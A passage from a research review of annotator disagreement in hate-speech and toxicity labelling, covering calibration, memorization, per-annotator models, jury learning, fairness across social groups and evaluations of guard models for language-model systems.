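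Memorization could still have caused the overconfidence. To bring the loss on contested training labels close to zero, a network has to produce very large raw scores, and it may then do the same for new comments. But overconfidence also occurs without memorized labels. Cheng and colleagues' logistic regression could not memorize labels, yet it was overconfident about individual opinion. Bisharat and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B, a language model they hadn't trained on any of these labels. The same 12-number calibration reduced its Brier score from 0.342 to 0.149, nearly as good as the scores of the classifiers trained on thousands of labelled comments.

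As a further check, the team hid one vote per comment during training and calibration, then tested how well each classifier predicted it. They reason that a classifier which had only memorized votes would fail. But they tested each classifier only on threads it hadn't trained on, so it had no votes on those comments to memorize. The test is still useful because it compares the classifiers with the comment's remaining votes as predictors of the hidden vote. Both classifiers had a Brier score of 0.49, while the remaining votes scored 0.61 (lower is better). With so few votes per comment, patterns from other comments predicted the next annotator's opinion better than a perfect memory of the votes already cast.

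Memorization does matter for the choice of calibration data. A classifier that has memorized its training labels predicts nearly all of them correctly, so its 0.99 probabilities look justified on the training comments. A temperature fitted to those comments would leave the classifier overconfident on new ones. Bisharat and colleagues avoided this by fitting the 12 numbers to predictions for comments the classifier hadn't trained on.

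Their ten training runs could also be used to roughly measure memorization. The team has released the predictions for left-out comments, which estimate the exclusion probability. Running each comment through the nine classifiers that trained on it would give the inclusion probability. The difference between the two probabilities, averaged over all comments with a 3-2 vote, would show how much the majority-label version memorized and whether the vote-trained version memorized less.

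### Men's and women's judgments

Closer agreement with the votes doesn't necessarily make a classifier fairer to the people who cast them. The Instagram data don't identify annotators, so Bisharat and colleagues tested this on EPIC, which records annotators' gender but asks about irony instead of harm. Men and women called almost the same share of items ironic, 32% and 30%, yet their majority answers differed on 26% of items. Some of those differences may be chance, because two small groups of voters will often have different majorities. These are the Brier scores against each group's votes:

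| Version | Men's votes | Women's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| The same, calibrated | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Calibration improved the fit to both groups by about 0.07, and training on vote shares improved it by another 0.007 for men and 0.005 for women. The gap between the groups stayed at 0.037 or 0.038. Part of that gap may come from the votes themselves, since a group with fewer or more evenly divided votes is harder to match.

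A single set of probabilities can't represent two groups that disagree. If 80% of men and 40% of women call an item ironic, a prediction of 0.6 is off by 0.2 for both, and moving it closer to one group moves it away from the other. Collecting more votes from the same people would make the 0.6 estimate more precise but wouldn't remove these errors. To represent both groups, a model needs information about whose judgment it is predicting.

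## Models of individual annotators and errors across social groups

A model that predicts each annotator's answer separately can represent disagreement between annotators. Researchers have built such models in three main ways, which can be illustrated with the post "Traitors deserve to be shot" from the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen trained annotators labelled the corpus, usually with three judging whether each post was hateful. A third of this post's annotators called it hateful, so its hard label is "not hateful".

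### Heads, embeddings and juries

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave every annotator a separate output. BERT turns the post into a list of numbers, $h$, which is the same for everyone. A small final layer for each annotator, called a head, then turns $h$ into a prediction of that person's answer. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_{j \in A} \log p_j(y_j \mid h),$$

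where $A$ is the set of annotators who labelled the post, $y_j$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave, and $p_j$ is the probability from that annotator's head. If three people labelled the post about traitors, it trains their three heads directly and affects the other 15 only through the layers they share. In the trained model, 7 of the 18 heads answered "hateful".

A head needs many labels to learn from. Davani and colleagues also tried the method on Reddit comments that 82 annotators had labeled for emotion. The model with heads beat an ordinary classifier on two of six emotions when it included all the annotators, and on four when it included only the 53 who had each given more than 1,000 labels, though the scores overlapped between runs.

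Annotator embeddings work better for people who labelled few posts. A single classifier receives the post and an embedding, which is a short list of numbers that describes the annotator. Running the classifier 18 times with 18 different lists gives 18 opinions on the post about traitors. People who label posts alike tend to get similar numbers, so the classifier can use one person's labels to predict another's. *AnnoBERT* (Yin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) computes the numbers from each annotator's past labels, much as a film site estimates a viewer's taste. The model then averages the embeddings of the people who labelled a post and predicts a single label for the group. In one of the paper's datasets, annotators had disagreed about all of the roughly 100 test posts labelled misogynistic, so deleting contested posts would have left no examples of misogyny to test on.

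*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts how an individual annotator would rate a text. It combines the text with an embedding for the annotator and embeddings for the groups that person belongs to, defined by attributes such as race, gender and political affiliation. The operator decides whose ratings count by specifying the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many such juries from the people who labelled the dataset, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

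Suppose nine of the 18 Gab annotators are women, and the model predicts that six of the women but only one of the men would call the post about traitors hateful. A jury of all 18 would vote 11 to 7 that the post is not hateful. A jury of just the nine women would vote 6 to 3 that it is. The decision changes only because the operator chose different jurors, since the model's predictions are the same in both cases.

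### How a vote of the heads restores the majority view

Davani and colleagues took a majority vote of the 18 heads' answers to compare their model with a BERT trained on majority labels. Measured against those labels, their model had an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for the BERT. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more hateful posts, with a recall of 60.0% compared with 68.8%. Seven heads classified the post about traitors as hateful, but the majority vote was "not hateful", the same as the hard label.

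Such a vote can remove a minority view more completely than training on majority labels does. Suppose 30% of annotators consistently find a certain expression hateful. In random panels of three, they form a majority on about 22% of the posts that contain it, so some of the training labels reflect their view. If the model instead has an accurate head for every annotator, 30% of the heads predict "hateful" on every such post but are always outvoted, so the model's final decisions never reflect the minority view it has learned.

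*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It groups annotators who often agree and gives each group one output head, which avoids training heads on very few labels. On 13 hate speech datasets, 12 of them in African languages or Moroccan Arabic, the version with a head per group had an average F1 of 73.9, against 61.2 for a classifier trained on majority labels. But the groups' outputs also go to a vote, and the score measures agreement with the majority label. Each group has one vote whatever its size, so two small groups can outvote a large one.

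Part of that gain seems to come from a weak baseline. On the English and isiZulu data, the majority-trained classifier scored about the same as if it had given every post the same answer. Without those two datasets, the average gain shrinks from 12.7 to 6.3 points.

The heads' individual answers are more informative than their combined vote. In the Gab data, the variance between heads tracked annotators' disagreement better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did. However, Davani and colleagues also trained a model directly to predict disagreement, and it did about as well, so separate heads aren't necessary for finding contested posts. Averaging can also reduce accuracy, as it did for Muhumuza and colleagues on contested posts with the majority label "offensive".

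### Perspectives or people?

A model that correctly predicts a person's votes may have memorized them, which doesn't help with new posts. It may instead have learned the person's habits, such as strictness about insults, which it can apply to new posts. Or it may have learned a perspective that many people share, in which case it should also predict the votes of people it hasn't trained on. Tests on new posts can rule out memorized votes as the explanation, but only tests on new annotators can show that the model has learned a shared perspective.

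Gordon and colleagues tested how well classifiers predict known annotators' ratings of new posts. The data came from 17,280 people in the United States who had rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five annotators per comment and about 20 comments per annotator. A classifier that gives one score per comment missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Information about the annotator's groups lowered the error to 0.81, and information identifying the individual annotator lowered it to 0.61.

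About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals. The model can't have memorized these ratings, because it hadn't trained on the comments, but it may have learned something as simple as how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work on the same data in which a classifier became far more accurate for individual raters when its score was moved up or down by a fixed amount for each of them. This adjustment corrects for a person's general strictness without any information about which comments they object to.

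In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested new annotators. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on five datasets, including the 350 DICES conversations and a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's ID number, demographics (age, gender, race and education), or both.

On new texts with known annotators, the background information improved predictions somewhat and the ID improved them much more. Adding background to the ID made no substantial difference. With new annotators, neither improved predictions more than negligibly over the text alone. The ID could not have helped, since a new ID carries no information about the annotator. But if the model had learned how, say, older women without a degree tend to rate offensiveness, it should have predicted the ratings of a new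 member of that group better than average.

Orlikowski and colleagues then examined why background had helped with known annotators. They compared people with a unique combination of the four traits to people with a common one. The gains were largest for people with unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for the others. The model was using the traits to identify individual annotators.

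Some features of the test make background information look less useful. The model could have trained on other people's ratings of the texts that the new annotators rated, so the text-only version could already predict the average rating well. Group differences may also be concentrated in a few items, as Saakyan and colleagues found for cultural differences, and an average over all texts would hide them.

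Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found that descriptions of people can be very useful for predicting their ratings. They used the same comments as Gordon and colleagues, and described each rater by demographics and survey answers, such as whether the rater thought toxic posts were a problem. The average error fell from 0.88 with the text alone to 0.69. However, fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one rater, so the full description could identify an individual rater here too.

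Two further results suggest that the information about raters does more than identify individuals. Giving the model an ID number for each rater raised the error slightly, to 0.92, though Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their language model makes poor use of arbitrary numbers. A version with only the rater's race, social media use and opinion about toxic posts had an error of 0.79, even though those answers rarely identify an individual, since about 31 raters on average shared each combination. Shared traits and attitudes may thus account for about half of the improvement, at least when the model has seen most of the raters in training.

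A person's earlier ratings are also useful. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) used the same comments. Their best model had an error of 0.75 with the text alone, 0.71 with demographics and 0.66 with the rater's past ratings. With all of these and the survey answers, the error fell to 0.61. Past ratings are also practical to collect, because a new annotator can supply some in a few minutes.

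The 2025 Learning with Disagreements contest supports the same conclusion, although none of its four datasets concerned harm. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team put examples of each annotator's earlier labels into a language model's prompt. The examples improved the model's predictions a great deal, while demographics hardly helped. On a dataset of irony with 506 annotators, the team's error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Errors were much lower on two small datasets where the same four people had labelled everything, but the leading systems on those datasets also used the annotators' written explanations. The organizers list as a limitation that every annotator in the tests had also been in the training data.

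Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) are more optimistic about demographics in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. Their model receives a person's full combination of traits, such as age, education, political ideology and sexuality. Training moves two people's representations closer together when they give a text the same label and further apart when they don't. The model's F1 score for individual labels was 0.725 on a hate speech dataset, compared with 0.608 for a model with a separate head for each annotator. On toxic comments, the scores were 0.645 and 0.543.

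The hate speech annotators had only about ten training labels each, so separate heads for each annotator were a weak baseline. The training data also included 2,315 of the 2,316 annotators, so the model may have used each person's combination of traits to identify them, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment. In the toxicity test set, the counts imply that 891 of the 2,656 annotators, about a third, were new. Zhang and Çöltekin report only one score for all annotators, but scoring the 891 separately would show whether the model had learned anything about groups that applies to new members.

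All these results measure how accurately models predict individuals' votes. They show that models learn the habits of particular annotators, but there is much weaker evidence that models learn perspectives that transfer to new annotators. None of the studies compares a model's accuracy on the votes it trained on with its accuracy on new ones, so it isn't known how many votes the models also memorized.

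Jury learning partly avoids the problem, because its jurors are always people from the dataset. But a jury of Black women is then drawn only from the Black women who labeled that dataset. If they are few or unusual, the operator will get a precise prediction of their views rather than those of Black women in general.

### Who bears the errors

The best-known early evidence of unfairness concerns African American English and comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the finding that toxicity classifiers rate texts with features of this dialect as more offensive than other texts. Fleisig and colleagues cite it for the finding that annotators were less likely to call a text in the dialect offensive if they were told that it was in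 African American English or that its author was probably Black. Some of the labels given without this information were therefore probably misreadings, and annotators who don't know the dialect are likely to misread texts in the same way.

A classifier can be unfair to the people who write posts, by removing harmless ones, or to the people who read them, by ignoring what they find harmful. Gordon and colleagues measured errors for readers. These are the average errors when predicting the ratings of people from four groups:

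| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per comment | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Jury learning | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The ordinary classifier's error was 29% larger for Black raters than for White raters. With a model of individual raters, the difference fell to 8%. Collecting more detailed votes doesn't necessarily narrow such gaps, since training on vote shares hardly changed the gap between men and women in Bisharat and colleagues' test on irony.

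The people a post attacks are often a small part of the annotator pool. If a group makes up 10% of annotators, a random panel of five includes no one from that group 59% of the time, and its members form a majority less than 1% of the time. The recorded label therefore depends almost entirely on annotators outside the group, even when everyone in the group would give the opposite answer.

Fleisig and colleagues built a model for such cases. One part predicts which group a comment targets, and another predicts how raters from that group would judge it. For raters in the targeted group, the average error fell from 0.89 to 0.73, and the error for the group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The paper doesn't count how often the majority overrules the targeted group. The part that identifies the target is unreliable. In a check of 100 comments, its answer was exactly right for 58% and at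 least partly right for 81%.

Davani, Atari and colleagues looked for stereotypes in annotators, then in labels, then in classifiers. They first asked 857 American adults to rate eight social groups for warmth and competence, and to judge 56 contested Gab posts that mentioned those groups. People marked about 3% more posts as hateful for each additional point they gave the mentioned group on an eight-point competence scale.

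Next, they examined the majority labels in the Gab Hate Corpus. This time they estimated stereotypes from how closely a group's name was associated with words for warmth and competence in a large body of English text. Annotators disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups with low scores. Posts about groups with a low competence score were also more likely to be labeled "hateful".

Finally, they trained three kinds of classifier 100 times each, on a random 80% of the corpus, and tested them on the rest. All three produced more false alarms on posts about groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. BERT wrongly flagged every harmless post that mentioned "bisexual", but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". One of the classifiers used only word counts from the posts, so it can't have learned stereotypes from earlier training on other text. It still made more false alarms on posts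 about the negatively stereotyped groups, but the association was weaker than for BERT. This suggests that the corpus causes part of the problem and BERT's earlier training may add to it.

The ordinary adults gave fewer "hateful" labels to posts about groups they thought incompetent, while the corpus and the classifiers had more such labels for groups stereotyped as incompetent. These studies therefore don't trace a single bias passing from people to machines. Davani, Atari and colleagues suggest that the trained annotators were more alert to attacks on marginalized groups, or that the corpus contains more hate against them.

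The way researchers collect posts can produce the same errors even when annotators aren't prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes bias in the labels from bias in the sample. Toxic posts make up no more than about 3% of Twitter, so researchers find them by searching for particular words and topics. If most of the collected posts with the word "gay" are hateful, a classifier may learn to flag the word even if every label is correct.

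### Two routes to unfair errors

A dialect phrase can lead to unfair decisions in two ways. If the phrase is fairly common and most annotators misread it as an insult, the classifier learns their shared bias as a general rule and applies it to new posts. If the phrase occurs in only a few training posts, their labels depend on who was on each panel. The classifier memorizes these unstable labels or fails to learn them, so its decision on the next post with the phrase depends partly on chance. Liu showed that the standard methods for correcting wrong labels are least reliable for such rare items.

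| | Shared bias | Few, unstable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion probability of the typical label | High | Lower |
| Memorization score | Near zero | High if the classifier fits the label |
| Errors after relabelling by new panels from the same pool | Mostly the same | Often different |
| Effect of more votes from the same pool | Confirms the mistake | Makes the labels more stable |

Shared bias and unstable labels both lead to more errors for the people who use the phrase, but the remedies differ. Annotators who know the dialect, or better instructions, can reduce a shared bias. If the labels are unstable, the dataset needs more posts and larger panels, and filtering out memorized examples may delete the only correctly labeled uses of the phrase.

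The evidence better supports shared patterns than memorized labels as the cause of these errors. Davani, Atari and colleagues found false alarms on posts outside the classifiers' training data, across 100 random training sets, so a few memorized labels are an unlikely cause. The errors on African American English are also systematic and in one direction. It is less certain that annotators' prejudice causes these patterns, because a skewed sample could also create them.

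The case for unstable labels has theory and a plausible setting behind it, but none of these studies measured memorization scores by dialect or social group. The setting is certainly common. Each post in the Gab experiment was in about 20 of the 100 test sets, so the reported counts imply that half of the group names occurred in no more than about 40 posts. "Non-binary" probably occurred in only one. For groups this rare, a high false-alarm rate may reflect one panel's vote.

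The same experiment could separate the two routes with little extra work. Each post was in the training data of about 80 classifiers and left out for about 20. Davani, Atari and colleagues recorded the predictions for left-out posts, which estimate the exclusion probability. Someone could repeat the runs, record the predictions for training posts as well, and take the difference as the memorization score. The standard error for a single post could be as large as about 0.125, but averages over dozens of posts would be more precise. High exclusion probabilities for wrong "hateful" labels would indicate a shared pattern, and high memorization scores would indicate unstable labels.

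### One rule for everyone

Perspectivism is the view that data, models and evaluation should keep annotators' differing judgments. One objection is that a platform has to make a single decision about each post. It can't delete the post about traitors for seven annotators and keep it for the other eleven. Users also need to know in advance what the rules allow, and to trust that the same rules apply to everyone. If an operator can change a verdict by choosing different jurors, the verdict may seem arbitrary, or the operator may choose jurors to get the one it wants.

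Gordon and colleagues reply that ordinary classifiers have a jury too, but nobody chose it. In their toxicity data, that implicit jury is 74% White. A platform that publishes the composition of its jury and uses it for every post still has a single rule, and critics can see whose judgment it relies on. When 16 online moderators designed juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the implicit jury had. Their juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of these differences may come from the change of model rather than the new jurors. Testing the new model with a jury that matched the dataset's original composition would have shown whether they did.

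The objection is stronger against juries whose membership changes with the subject of the post. Gordon and colleagues suggest that an operator might fill six of twelve seats with women when a post concerns sexual harassment, or with Black jurors when it concerns Black Lives Matter. Two equally insulting posts on different subjects would then have different juries. A perspectivist can answer that "ask the people under attack" is also a general rule, because it protects every group in the same way. Fleisig and colleagues defend it by arguing that these people suffer the harm and usually know most about it. But the system must identify the target correctly, which theirs often failed to do, and members of a group may disagree.

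The importance of this dispute depends on the platform's policy. When annotators apply detailed guidelines, as in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, they seldom disagree, so modeling them individually adds little. But if a policy bans whatever is "offensive" or likely to drive people away, the company has to decide which readers' reactions it means.

A platform can also keep one rule for its decisions and use predicted disagreement to choose which posts to review more closely. Fleisig and colleagues propose sending a post to human moderators when the targeted group would probably disagree with the majority. A wrong prediction then takes up some of a moderator's time, whereas in an automatic jury it could lead the platform to remove a harmless post or leave a threat online.

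## Tests of guard models for language model systems

Disputes over what counts as harmful affect guard models as well as hate speech detectors, but language models write many of the guard models' training labels. A guard model's output can determine whether a chatbot answers a user. Researchers have tested how accurate guard models are, how often they agree with each other and whether their decisions change when the text is reworded, but these tests didn't include memorization scores.

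### One verdict for a prompt and a reply

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a guard called LeanGuard on a public corpus of 127,465 examples. The labels in such corpora come from both people and language models. They record whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply complies or refuses. LeanGuard is a pretrained language model with a separate head for each of these three labels. Training runs for one epoch and minimizes the sum of three cross-entropy losses, all with hard labels.

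Other guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. Each example in the training corpus comes with reasoning written to support its recorded label, so a guard trained on a contested example learns the argument for only one side. When Na had such a guard reason again about the same inputs, the majority verdict changed on about 5% of them. This result measures the guard's consistency but doesn't show whether people would agree with its verdicts.

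A single label also doesn't show what the annotators disagreed about. Some may object to the prompt while others judge only the reply, or they may interpret a half-hearted refusal differently. Oesterling and colleagues give an example from BeaverTails in which someone asks how much it costs to bribe the referee of a girls' soccer match. The recorded label is "safe", but the language models that annotated the exchange for their study split evenly to within half a percentage point.

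Contested labels in a benchmark also make it harder to count a guard's errors. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its guard's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong benchmark labels. The guard's developers made this judgment themselves, so it isn't an independent estimate.

*Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish guard model trained on soft labels, which preserve annotator disagreement. The evaluation assigns a text to a category if at least 60% of annotators did, but the guard's cut-off is a score of 0.5. If 55% of annotators call a text hateful and the guard outputs 0.55, the score matches the annotators exactly, but the evaluation counts it as a false positive.

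### Guards with different policies

Guards can also disagree because their developers ban different things. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five language models 346 harmful questions, with and without documents to consult, and had three guards judge the replies. LlamaGuard-3 follows a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and WildGuard has four broad categories of its own. These are the shares of replies that each guard called unsafe:

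| Subject of the question | LlamaGuard-3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The overall rates are similar, but ShieldGemma flagged only about one of 400 replies about fraud. Random errors wouldn't produce such a gap. None of ShieldGemma's four policies mentions fraud, which probably explains much of it.

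Cohen's kappa was 0.66 for LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. At these flag rates, a kappa of 0.66 means the two guards gave the same verdict on about 90% of replies. But most replies were harmless, and both guards flagged only about 56% of the replies that at least one of them flagged. For the pairs with ShieldGemma, the share was about 40%.

If a developer used ShieldGemma to label training data for a new guard, the new guard could learn from thousands of consistent examples that fraud is acceptable. Those labels would have memorization scores near zero. If the developer instead combined labels from all three guards without recording their source, similar replies about fraud would have different labels for no reason visible in the text. The new guard would have to memorize those labels or fail to learn some of them.

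*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards and found that they resist adversarial attacks better when the risk is severe.

### Label flips under paraphrase

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, November 2025) tested whether six guards change their verdicts when a reply is reworded. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, replied to prompts from ToxiGen, paraphrased its replies, and then discarded paraphrases that it classified as having a different meaning. Each guard gave every version a probability of being safe, with 0.5 as the threshold. A reply counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases fell on the opposite side of the threshold from the original.

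These are the flip rates, grouped by the guard's score for the original reply:

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard v3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard v3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
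| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous group are unsurprising, because a small change in the score can move it across the threshold. Flips in the confidently unsafe group are more worrying. Between a third and three quarters of these replies had a paraphrase that the guard classified as safe, so an unsafe verdict often depended on the exact wording.

The counting rule makes the rates look high, however. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, a reply with ten paraphrases has about a 40% chance of counting as flipped. The unsafe groups also seem to be small. For example, the flip rate across all replies that LLaMA Guard 1B scored below 0.5 was 79.49%, which would match 31 flipped replies out of 39.

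Selection may explain some of the contrast between safe and unsafe replies. The guards rated most replies safe, so a reply with a very low score is more likely than most to have got that score because of a quirk of wording. Paraphrasing removes the quirk, and the score moves back toward "safe". This is still brittleness, but it would happen even if the guards had not memorized any labels.

Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. In one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access", and LLaMA Guard's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. The first could be a demand to keep immigrants out, while the second sounds like security advice, so the difference in scores may be justified.

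Of the pairs in a standard set of sentence pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent, people rated only 64% as very similar. That figure is probably too low for this experiment, because only a quarter of all pairs in the set were very similar. If 80% of the candidate paraphrases were good and Qwen made errors at the same rates, about 96% of those it accepted would be good. A few bad paraphrases can still inflate the flip rate, because one is enough for a reply to count as flipped.

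Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of a reply the same score. Using the versions' average score as the target made the guards lean toward "safe", which can reduce flips but lowered their accuracy. They therefore chose a lower target when a few versions had unusually high scores and a higher one when a few had unusually low scores. With this method, LLaMA Guard 8B's average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

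That average weights the three groups equally, although the confidently safe group is by far the largest. With the replies split only at the threshold, flips became less common among replies rated unsafe for all six guards, but more common among replies rated safe for five of the six. The share of all replies that flip may therefore not have fallen.

### Flips and calibration

Pinneri and Louizos report that flips and calibration are linked in both directions. Their training lowered the calibration error of LLaMA Guard 8B from 0.256 to 0.183, and calibrating a guard seemed to reduce its flips. Temperature scaling, for example, cut ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate in the ambiguous group from 51% to 3%.

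The second half of this link results from how the replies were grouped, according to the paper's appendix. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so every reply that flipped before scaling still flips afterwards. Among the replies that ShieldGemma 2B rated unsafe, the flip rate was 63.6% both before and after. The rate in the ambiguous group fell only because many stable replies moved into it from the confident groups.

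Training didn't improve calibration for every guard. It made Granite Guardian 2B flip less often on both sides of the threshold, but the model's calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.089. These calibration errors compare the guards with BeaverTails' recorded labels, so they don't show whether the guards were too confident where annotators disagreed.

The flips also don't show memorization. The guards hadn't trained on these newly written replies, so a memorized label could have affected their verdicts only through a similar training text.

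### Random flips and new human labels

Na tested how well guards tolerate wrong labels by flipping a share of the training labels at random. LeanGuard's average F1 score fell by about 0.81 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and that of T5, a smaller language model, by 1.55:

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5 | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

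Such tolerance is what one would expect from random flips. If a share $p$ of similar prompts have the label "harmful" and each label flips with probability $\eta$, the new share is

$$p' = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p.$$

With $\eta = 0.3$, a share of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and a share of 0.2 becomes 0.38. Every share stays on the same side of 0.5, so a guard with enough data makes the same decisions as it would without the flipped labels. LeanGuard also trains for only one epoch, which leaves little time to memorize those labels. Na doesn't report how many it fitted.

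Random label flips push a classifier's probabilities toward 0.5, an effect that F1 at a fixed threshold does not measure. With 30% of labels flipped, the probabilities that best fit those labels all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so an operator who blocks everything above 0.8 would block nothing.

Systematic errors are different because they can move the share of "harmful" labels for a whole kind of prompt across 0.5. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful, a fifth of the harmful ones use a fictional cover story, and the labelling model marks all of those harmless. Only 10% of the labels are wrong, as in Na's mildest test, but the guard learns to let harmful prompts with fictional cover stories through. If it is otherwise perfect, its recall is 80% and its F1 falls by 11 points. If the same model also labelled the benchmark, the guard scores 100 and the benchmark doesn't reveal the error. Human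 errors can be systematic too, as Wei and colleagues found with photographs.

WildGuardMix, a widely used collection of prompts and replies, may contain errors of this sort. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected new human labels for 1,275 of its prompts. They chose prompts whose average probability of harm, according to three classifiers, was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six students described what each user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The team then reduced these ratings to two labels.

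The new and old labels differed for 27.5% of prompts. Students changed "safe" to "harmful" for 18.7% of the adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, but for 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the automated labellers missed disguised harm more often than people did.

However, the students also disagreed with each other (kappa 0.55). If about half the prompts are harmful, that kappa means two students gave the same binary label roughly 78% of the time. A student would therefore have changed about 22% of the labels even if another student had written the originals. Much of the 27.5% may be ordinary disagreement rather than corrected mistakes.

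To compare the labels, the team had a large language model write reasoning in support of each label and trained a smaller model on the result. The smaller model's mean F1 on held-out data was 0.800 with the old labels and 0.811 with the new ones. Adding the students' descriptions of what users wanted raised it to 0.822. The gain from the new labels alone is small, since scores in another of the team's experiments varied by about 0.01 between runs that differed only in their sampled training data.

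The comparison also does not isolate contested prompts. The team selected prompts that classifiers were unsure about, but people may well agree on those prompts, and only 225 of them had more than one human label. The improvement shows that the labels affect accuracy, but not whether the guard had memorized the old labels.

### Language models as judges of contested posts

If language models write a guard's labels, it matters how they label items that annotators disagree about. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, asked 12 language models to classify the Multi-Domain Agreement tweets without training on them. The six commercial models averaged 88.3% accuracy on tweets with unanimous votes, 71.9% on 4-1 votes and 57.4% on 3-2 votes. Much of this decline reflects the accuracy ceiling.

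To measure confidence, the team ran each model at five temperatures from 0 to 1 and averaged its yes-or-no answers. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often. On tweets that split the annotators 3-2, GPT-4o's average squared distance from the annotators' vote share was 0.193. A model with the same accuracy that never varied its answer would score 0.240, and one that always answered 50% would score 0.01. GPT-4o was therefore much closer to complete certainty than to the annotators' split. Agreement between repeated runs was also high on these tweets, with a kappa above 0.75.

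The method exaggerates confidence, though. A model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.7 will choose that label every time at temperature 0 and 97% of the time at 0.25. Its measured confidence, averaged over the five temperatures, is 0.85. The models may well be overconfident, but these figures can't show by how much.

A judge this consistent is like a fixed panel with one member, so a guard can learn its habits as a general rule. The language models labeled tweets offensive more than half the time when annotators had voted 3-2 that they were inoffensive. A guard trained on the models' labels could learn to be equally severe, and its training data would not show that annotators had disagreed.

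Developers can instead train a model to report how divided people are. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, had models produce a label, a short explanation and a confidence score. In the first stage of training, the label on a tweet that split annotators 3-2 counts a third as much as the label on a unanimous one, while its explanation counts for more. In the second stage, the model earns a higher reward the closer its confidence score is to the annotators' vote share.

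On the Multi-Domain Agreement tweets, the average distance between Qwen-3 8B's confidence and the vote share was 0.196 after ordinary training on majority labels and 0.160 with the new method. Accuracy rose slightly, from 81.7% to 83.6%. Training the model to give explanations and confidence scores alone reduced the distance to 0.173, almost two thirds of the improvement. The comparison doesn't include a majority-trained model with temperature scaling, which Bisharat and colleagues found to be a strong alternative that needs much less computation.

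### Testing whether contested labels cause flips

None of these studies connects label flips to training items that annotators disagreed on. Pinneri and Louizos had no annotator votes, and Na measured accuracy instead of flips. The theory that links fitted noise to brittle decisions therefore remains untested for guard models.

Comparing raw flip rates wouldn't show whether a guard has memorized contested texts, because guards tend to be less sure about them. Suppose rewording shifts a guard's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The guard's verdict then flips 34% of the time on a contested text with a score of 0.6, but only 0.16% of the time on an uncontested text with a score of 0.95. The verdict on the contested text flips about 200 times as often, even though the guard has memorized neither text.

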